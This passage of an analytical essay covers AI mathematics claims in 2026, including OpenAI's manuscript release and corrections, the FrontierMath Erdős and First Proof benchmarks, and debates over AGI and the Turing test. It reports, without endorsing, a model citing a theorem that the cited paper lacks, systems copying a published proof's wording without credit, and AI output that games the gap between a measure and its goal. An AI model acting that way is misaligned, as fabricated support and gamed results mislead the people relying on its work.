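On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, mostly by another unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The manuscripts cover fields from algebra to mathematical logic. OpenAI's headline figures don't count the Erdős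 problems separately, so they can't be added to the tally of solved problems on Bloom's list.

The release was more open in some respects than the one in May. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. It had also consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which said the batch included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings. OpenAI ignored the panel's recommendation to name the model and publish the prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

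About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives the number as 300, which is about 42% of 722. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain mistakes.

Readers found errors almost at once. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawals are probably why Jiang and colleagues later counted 719 manuscripts rather than 722. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up just over 2% of the release,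 but this isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked the other 705 with the same care. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the results were already known.

Mathematicians still disagreed widely in late November, when Infobae collected their reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the majority that had no Lean proof. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release had begun "a new era" for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

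An expert who can't follow a badly written proof can't check it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved. He could not make sense of the manuscript, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The same article reports that ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination, but a chatbot's opinion of a proof is weak evidence either way. The unit distance proof was much easier to assess. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought checking had gone smoothly because the full argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time for a longer one.

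It's also unclear who chose the October problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about it. If they are right, those solutions may still be good mathematics, but the problems lack the history of failed human attempts that made the unit distance result so striking. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

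## Fixed benchmarks built from unsolved or unpublished problems

Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. He names four shortcomings of this evidence, and Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models. They try to fix all five with their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős.

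| Shortcoming | In many announcements | In FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | Readers don't know how many problems the system tried | The results cover all 68 conjectures |
| Hidden costs | The number of attempts and the computing bill are secret | Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours |
| Human guidance | Mathematicians may have steered the model | The model works alone, using published software |
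| Contamination | The solution, or most of it, may be in the literature | All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026 |
| No comparison across models | Companies try different problems in different conditions | Every model gets the same conjectures and limits |

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 problems that were open on his site in August 2026. He wanted problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He also avoided pairs of problems where solving one would immediately solve the other.

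The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems, because two are split into parts. One of these two, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, asks how many colours a plane needs so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture, so a single discovery could add three to a model's score.

To score, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Some other benchmarks of open problems require an object that a computer can check, such as a particular graph, but most open problems need a proof of a general statement instead. Checking can also fail. In July 2026, one such benchmark lost two problems because its checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

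Fifty of the formal statements come from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented it. An automated system wrote the other 18, and he checked that each matched the original problem.

The model works without internet access but has Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the assigned statement and makes no extra assumptions. A model that redefined "prime" to make a conjecture trivial would therefore fail.

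The safeguard against contamination is good but not perfect. Adamczewski and Bloom write that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature, but the "open" label on Bloom's site can't guarantee that. An overlooked solution is much less likely here than in the sweeps over the whole list, because specialists have studied most of these problems extensively. The literature does contain partial results and useful techniques, which a model may combine into a solution, as mathematicians often do.

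### Two solutions out of 68

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models: a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Astra actually solved three in that run, but one solution exceeded the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software that enforced the limit used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that reached the limit had really cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded Astra's $405 disproof of Problem 1.

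That was the right decision for comparing models, since the others had stopped at $300. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $140 still available, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure.

A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on what companies charge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a newer Astra, launched on 17 November, costs 20% less. At those prices, the same disproof of #1 would have cost about $324 and still exceeded the limit, but a 26% cut would have raised the score to three without any change in ability.

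Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different software. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they brought the number of conjectures it had solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
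| #1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved #74 and #126 every time, always for less than $300, and never solved any of the other three within that amount, so its score of two was not a fluke. The scores of zero are less certain, because each of the other models had only one attempt per conjecture. A model that could solve each of #74 and #126 half the time would miss both in a quarter of runs.

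### What Astra proved

The solution to #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is the easiest to follow. A tree is a connected network of points and links with no loops. The conjecture says that a network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every possible tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. For example, with *k* = 3, a network of four points and three links must contain two links that share a point.

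Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and a collection of Erdős's graph problems called the conjecture one of the most tantalizing in its field. Astra's proof is surprisingly short:

- List the network's points in every possible order. In each list, count the points that have a link to the first one. If the network has *m* links, the total over all the lists is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
- If some tree with *k* points is missing from the network, an inductive argument shows that the total can't exceed (*k* − 2)*n*!.
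- Comparing the two shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a network with more links must contain the tree.

Problem 126 asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has the sums 3, 4 and 5, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes is at least a fixed multiple of log *n*. Astra raised this lower bound to a fixed multiple of √*n*, which grows far faster. Its four successful attempts produced three distinct arguments, all elementary.

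Problem #74 is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even when every finite part of it is very close to needing only two. Astra showed that three colours are enough for the whole network if its finite parts are close enough to needing only two.

Bloom considers the proof of #571 the hardest of the five, and says it will take time to work out how it relates to the extensive earlier work on the problem. Lean makes it very likely that all five solutions are correct, but mathematicians still have to decide how new the ideas in them are. The proof of #548 shows that a famous problem may not need a long or complicated solution.

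### Working out the price of a solution

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, dividing $300 per attempt by a success rate of 3%. Dividing the $20,400 cost of 68 attempts by the two solutions gives a similar figure, $10,200. Both figures include the cost of the failures, unlike the $218 that Astra spent on #74 in that run.

The estimate assumes that every attempt stopped at $300. Because of the pricing mistake, the unsuccessful attempts cost nearly twice that, so the run must have cost about $37,000 at Astra's actual prices, or roughly $12,000 for each of the three solutions, including #1.

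Two successes are also too few to estimate the cost precisely. A system with a true success rate between 1% and 8% could plausibly solve two of 68 problems, so the cost could be from about $4,000 to $30,000.

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it solved. That may still be cheap for a problem like Erdős–Sós, but the average is misleading because Astra solved some of the problems for under $300 and failed on most at every price tried. Its 172 completed attempts on 56 of the conjectures all failed. A second run of the same model would probably solve #74 and #126 again and little else, so we can't conclude that another $50,000 would buy five more solutions.

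### Seventeen solved by late October

By 29 October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom had listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. These include Astra's five, and OpenAI's large October release solved many of the problems at once. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark.

Seventeen out of 68 is 25%, but this isn't directly comparable to Astra's 3%, because solvers outside Epoch AI had no $300 limit and the total combines the successes of everyone who tried. The 17 solutions are still better evidence than 17 unconnected announcements would be. Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them, so a sceptic can't say that the solvers picked easy problems and exaggerated their importance afterwards.

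The 3% figure can also understate what AI can do on these problems, because it comes from one attempt by a pre-release model on a small budget. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved more of them with a larger budget.

### First Proof and its unpublished answers

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems that people have solved but not yet published, so none is beyond human ability. Each problem's contributor can also estimate how hard it was.

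In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions in February and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try them for about a week, with no formal grading and no check that the AI had worked alone. Scientific American reported that a partial proof of a problem from the Fields medallist Martin Hairer turned up in an archived copy of his own website. It also reported many confident claims from people who couldn't judge whether their AI's proof was right.

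The second batch, from June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set, with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a simple prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check an answer.

The contributors' proofs were at most eight pages long. The contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and wrote down in advance how new and difficult their arguments were. They also tried their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten in the final set. The organisers dropped two other candidates whose answers followed too easily from published work. This screening makes the set a little harder for AI than an ordinary selection of research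 problems.

Thirty specialists graded the answers, with two or three specialists assigned to each answer. They knew the systems only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. The four possible grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the organisers counted the top two as passes. A correct answer could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

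Between them, the four systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. The best, a harness called ProofCouncil, passed six and produced no answer to another because of a technical fault. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, each passed five, and Princeton's Momus passed one.

Nature wrote that the systems had fallen short of top mathematicians, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the result as a school grade. These comparisons are unfair to the systems because a problem could enter the test only if a mathematician had already solved it, which guaranteed people ten out of ten. Each contributor also worked in their own field, often for weeks, and no person has tried all ten problems in 24 hours.

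### What the referees found in the answers

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. The mathematicians behind Problem 6 had spent four or five months on it, but two systems produced essentially flawless proofs, one of which cost $11. The mathematician Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on Problem 4, using a third of his working time, and every system failed to solve it.

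One of those failures shows why the benchmark needed expert referees. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and the model deduced its answer from it.

Problem 2 shows that keeping the answer unpublished doesn't rule out contamination. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had adapted it from a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could answer it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof to the new setting, which took some skill but didn't require them to find the main idea. Some copied his terminology and labels without citing the paper, which the organisers said would have counted as plagiarism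 if a human author had done it.

Problem 5, about a randomly changing equation, is better evidence of original work. Its contributors had needed four to five weeks and a team with different kinds of expertise. ProofCouncil solved it by another method and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless.

### The October batch

The third batch used ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 counted as a pass. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

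| System | Main model | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The information about base models in the table comes from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). MerLean uses Astra but did worse than Astra alone, so these scores are for whole systems, not for models. Siege's low score partly reflects caution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five problems, so three of its five attempts passed.

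First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, that figure holds only if it is given credit for the June problem it never answered. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With ten problems in each batch, a gain of two could also be due to luck or an easier set. But every October problem received at least one correct answer, so the benchmark may soon be too easy to separate the best systems.

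Astra's ten answers on First Proof cost $36, or about $5 for each one that passed, compared with roughly $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős. The same model can look cheap and reliable on First Proof but expensive and mostly unsuccessful on FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof uses problems from many fields that have short known proofs, and it accepts answers in ordinary language. FrontierMath Erdős uses open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, that Bloom picked for their difficulty, and it accepts only Lean proofs.

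### Taste, formal proof and leaked answers

Both benchmarks depend on somebody's choice of problems. Bloom's selection, which he calls "very personal and subjective", includes seven problems about Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. One new insight into those sets might conceivably settle all seven and raise a model's score by ten percentage points. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random, which removes the influence of the selector's taste, but a random conjecture may interest hardly anyone.

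The Lean requirement probably makes FrontierMath Erdős underestimate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it, especially if the argument relies on theorems missing from Lean's library. The Lean version of the unit distance disproof is so long that a model finding the argument under these rules would very likely have scored nothing. The requirement may also favour elementary proofs like those of #74 and #126.

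First Proof avoids that burden, but each round needs about thirty experts, and their grades depend partly on judgement. It also accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. Anonymous grading and published referee reports make it much harder for that money to influence the scores.

Solutions also leak into training data. Adamczewski and Bloom say that no model they had tested by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 conjectures were still unsolved. Later models may learn the solutions, and the remedy is to compare all models only on conjectures still open at the cutoff. Removing the 17 solved by October would leave 51, on which all five original models scored zero in the benchmark run. First Proof uses new problems in each batch, which deals with leakage but makes progress between batches hard to measure.

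Neither benchmark measures whether AI can find good questions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving things, but have no concrete proposal for testing it. Tao fears that Goodhart's law will apply to mathematics if people pursue solving problems at the expense of new theories and understanding. The contributor of Problem 7 in First Proof's second batch said that the novelty lay in defining a new kind of mathematical object, whose properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood the definition. All four AI systems solved the problem, but he had given them the definition, so the test didn't measure whether they could have come up with it.

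## How milestones become claims about general intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AGI already exists. Their fields range from philosophy and linguistics to data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran Turing tests with Cameron Jones.) Chen and colleagues spell out the steps from a milestone to general intelligence, which headlines tend to skip, so readers can check each one.

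### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the comment that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They reject the stricter requirements that a system be perfect, master every task, work the way a human mind does or outperform people.

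They also reject the idea of one decisive test. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy news site, quotes their view that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", just as it does when people judge each other. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
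- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any humans would meet it.

The argument therefore depends little on either public marker. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is evidence only for the lowest tier. The mathematical evidence is in the second tier and comes from olympiads, whose problems already have known solutions. The comment appeared three months before OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and its argument doesn't need that result.

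The argument is strongest in its emphasis on breadth. Passing one test doesn't show whether a system can do anything else, so Chen and colleagues point to many different things that the same kind of system can do. But several passes are much stronger evidence than one only if the tests measure different abilities. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general, and a general system is twice as likely as a narrow one to pass each of three tests. If the results are independent, passing all three raises the chance to 47%. If one narrow skill is enough to pass all three, the chance stays near 18%, which is what the first pass alone would give.

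Typed chats, olympiad papers and PhD-level exam questions are all short written tasks with clear instructions. Passing all of them is stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing one, but weaker than the length of the list suggests, because the tasks are so alike. A month-long project with vague goals would be a more independent test.

### Replies to the Nature comment

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change of term could mislead readers, because many people use "AGI" for something more specific, such as a machine that could replace most office workers. Someone could accept that language models have broad abilities without accepting that they could replace those workers.

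Daniel Story raised a related problem in the comments on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving around and handling objects. But they answer the objection that language models have no bodies by calling it an "anthropocentric bias" and pointing out that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Story replies that their definition was anthropocentric to begin with. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that people can do through text, but that would also narrow their conclusion.

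Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. The comment concedes that language models don't do this unprompted, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. This reply is reasonable if intelligence means knowing and reasoning, but it is weaker under the comment's own definition, because people's cognitive tasks include deciding what to do next.

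Tim Maudlin used a version of Block's stored conversations to argue that good answers alone can't establish intelligence. He added that shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but they should stop trusting a glance if they learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, which is a good reason to discount fluent conversation. It is a weaker reason to discount a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, since there was no original to imitate.

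Nature later published a short reply, *AI and the human mind*, in which Vannacci (2026) argues that intelligence is the only explanation people have for human thought. He argues that statistical prediction of the next piece of text already fully explains a language model's output. He would accept a system as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

No machine could meet that condition, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people wouldn't meet the condition either. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it found the von Mangoldt chain for Problem 1196. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers "lack a detailed account" of how such abilities emerged. Vannacci is right that people know more about how language models came about than about how minds did, but this doesn't show that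 the models lack general intelligence.

Some replies were hostile, but Martin Peterson called the comment "pretty good and convincing" and reminded other readers that it was not a peer-reviewed paper. Chen and colleagues make a good case that critics often demand things of machines that they don't demand of people. Their case that language models can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks is weaker, because showing this would require a survey of those tasks rather than a handful of impressive results.

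### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means dropping a test as soon as a machine passes it. Critics answer that the machine passed without general intelligence, so the test must have been poor. Rapaport (2026), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, sorts views on the Turing test into three groups. Some people think language models passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, some think they passed but aren't intelligent, and some think they never passed. Rapaport argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people consider a language model intelligent.

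Dropping a test can be reasonable. Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations". Nobody accuses them of moving the goalposts, because a calculator can't do anything else. Similarly, Eugene Goostman's result was a good reason to distrust five-minute chats with untrained judges. But a critic who drops a test needs evidence that the system is narrow. If the only evidence is that it's a machine, no test could count in a machine's favour, and the critic should say so before the test takes place.

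It helps to check when an objection to the Turing test first appeared. Block published his in 1981, French in 1990, and Hayes and Ford in 1995, so people who repeat these objections today are not inventing excuses to dismiss a machine's success. An objection that first appears after a machine passes the test deserves more suspicion, though it can still be correct.

Gowers was less impressed by a disproof of the unit distance conjecture than he would have been by a proof. He had been far more alarmed during the evening when he believed it was a proof, which suggests he didn't draw the distinction afterwards for convenience.

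Many disputes about whether someone has moved the goalposts come from people judging different claims. Tao writes the claim that AI can do mathematics as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will do some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Depending on how the blanks are filled, the claim can be modest enough for a single solved Erdős problem to confirm, or so strong that it says AI will soon do most research cheaply and without supervision. Someone who denied the strong claim in 2024 and still denies it hasn't moved the goalposts. Tao also warns that people confuse whether such a claim is true with whether they want it to be.

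The standard of comparison is also undefined. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even if AGI means matching humans at most tasks, people can still argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. These choices matter because most adults could find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen but couldn't begin to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

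### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

One way to keep the criteria for a milestone from changing is to write them down years in advance. Kurzweil and Kapor did this in 2002, when they bet on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

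The test set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) is much stricter than any that language models have passed. A committee of three, with one member from each side of the bet and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three humans whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three humans by text for two hours, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The humans must try to seem human, and all four candidates may make up a life story.

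The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

The second condition stops a computer from winning just because generous judges call everyone human. It also introduces some luck. Even a perfect imitator could fail a trial, because someone has to come last. The committee would have to decide how many of the trials the computer has to pass, because the general rules don't include a number.

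A two-hour interview is 24 times as long as the five minutes Jones and Bergen allowed in their main experiments. A judge could return to an earlier answer an hour later, test the candidate's knowledge of its supposed profession or teach it a new game. The committee can also choose specialists as judges, who appear not to have judged any published three-party test of language models.

Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money. There seems to be no public report of a session or of Kapor conceding. Kurzweil had expected a long period of false alarms. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that early claims of a pass would be "debunked by knowledgeable observers, probably including myself", according to *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed*, which covers the Eugene Goostman affair.

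Forecasters disagree about who will win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% for Kurzweil's side in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. A month later, on the play-money site Manifold, two markets listed under *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55%. These figures are a year old, and better models have come out since. But they date from after Jones and Bergen posted the 73% win rate, so forecasters evidently didn't think that result had settled the bet.

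### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

A more widely quoted forecast asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. It dates from January 2020, and its early wording survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must be able to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
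- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

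The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an exam problem, so that four separate programs packaged together would not qualify.

In that early version, from 2020, a system that met these criteria counted as "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus now calls such a system only "weakly general", and a separate question covers the first "general" AI. The early text already described its definition as "an arguably somewhat lower bar", so the change is a smaller shift in standards than it looks. The four tasks are also a strange sample of human abilities, since they include an old video game but nothing resembling a job.

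In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and business, suggested in a post that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote that GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test equivalent to the Loebner one, GPT-3 had met the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 had done well enough on the SAT. But these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. A newer model may well be able to do all three tasks, though someone would still have to demonstrate it.

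The Turing test criterion is the most doubtful of Mollick's three. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which a person is trying to make the system fail. The judges who picked GPT-4.5 mostly made small talk, so their verdicts are poor evidence of how it would do with judges who came prepared.

In October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a forecasting question on Metaculus, showed an estimate of 17 October 2027. A later, undated copy of the Metaculus question list put the estimate only 44 days earlier, at 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. That range of more than three years shows how unsure the forecasters are. The same list gave an estimate of November 2030 for the first general AI.

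The date Metaculus records may also be later than the date AI first had the required abilities. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a capable system or when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. Companies have little to gain from proving that their newest models meet criteria such as playing a 1980s video game.

### From a result to a headline

Most people learn about a milestone from a headline and never read the rules of the bet or the statement of the theorem. Erdős posed the unit distance conjecture in 1946, so calling it an 80-year-old problem is accurate. But the phrase suggests that people spent 80 years trying and failing to do what the model did, when most of them had been looking for a proof and the model found a counterexample.

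Ars Technica reported in a headline that the model had solved "a famous math problem that stumped humans", but Erdős's original question of how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart is still open. Quanta Magazine, which is usually careful, wrongly describes the conjecture as about "how many evenly spaced points can be placed on a plane". The conjecture counts pairs, and the points don't have to be evenly spaced.

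These headlines report real successes but emphasize the facts that make them sound largest, usually the problem's age and fame. They rarely include the number of failed attempts, partly because the company that ran the model often hasn't published it. In the October 2025 episode, it was a company executive who exaggerated, and journalists helped correct the claim.

Quanta Magazine describes the Erdős problems as "a series of PR coups" for the largest technology firms. Tao says the AI industry's financial incentives reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement". A solved Erdős problem is easy to quote because readers don't need to follow the mathematics to understand that an open problem has been solved.

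Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, observes that chief executives and employees of AI start-ups are vastly over-represented among people who proclaim the "end of human mathematics". He gives no count, and people at AI companies may also know things that outsiders don't. Still, his observation is a good reason to check whether people with no financial stake in AI hold the same opinion.

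Commercial pressure can also raise the standard for AGI. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders often define AGI by what would be profitable, such as perfect reliability, and so expect more of a machine than of any individual person.

Until the unit distance result in May 2026, most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that this surprised him, given how much attention the problems had received from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups. Company publicity therefore can't account for all the news about them. Anyone can rerun a public model on the same problem, as Arb Research did with #1196, so claims about public models are easier to check than claims about unreleased ones.

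A public model's success also depends on how people use it. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy check the answer, and repeats this until he has something that seems to work. Companies have built programs that automate much the same loop. A headline that names only the model leaves out this procedure and the number of rounds it took.

### Goodhart's law and the count of solved problems

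The popular form of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording.

In an essay based on his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao writes that mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. These goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which other people learned and which eventually reached the textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress toward the other goals. If people pursue that number for its own sake, it can stop reflecting that progress.

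Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to break it. The first is that companies profit from results that are easy to quote. The second is that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. In Aletheia's sweep, for example, most of the technically correct answers solved a different question from the one intended.

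Tao then tries to state what mathematicians want from problem-solving. The goal "solve as many problems as possible" rewards wrong proofs. Requiring verification fixes that, but it still allows proofs that are correct and incomprehensible. So he adds that someone must explain the proof clearly, that other mathematicians must digest and accept it, and finally that it should become part of the standard theory of its field. A system can solve problems and verify the proofs quickly, while the later stages still move at human speed.

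Even clear writing can become a bad target, because a polished AI proof may make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones. Tao notes that human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. He suggests that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he would consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if it passes Lean's checks.

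Tao asks readers to assume that AI will become good at research mathematics and then considers what mathematicians should value, so his essay is not evidence that AI has reached that point. Under Goodhart's law, the count of solved problems becomes a less reliable sign of how much mathematicians understand or how generally capable the systems are, but no particular proof becomes less true. The proof of #1196 would be just as good if a company had paid for it as an advertisement.

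Similarly, a persona prompt that tells a model to use slang can raise its win rate on the Turing test without adding to what it knows. Someone who tracked only win rates would record this as progress.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a benchmark score, a contribution to a Lean library, a finished formalization project and a claim to have solved an open problem are different achievements, not successive levels of a single ability. Reading them as steps towards AGI requires a separate argument.

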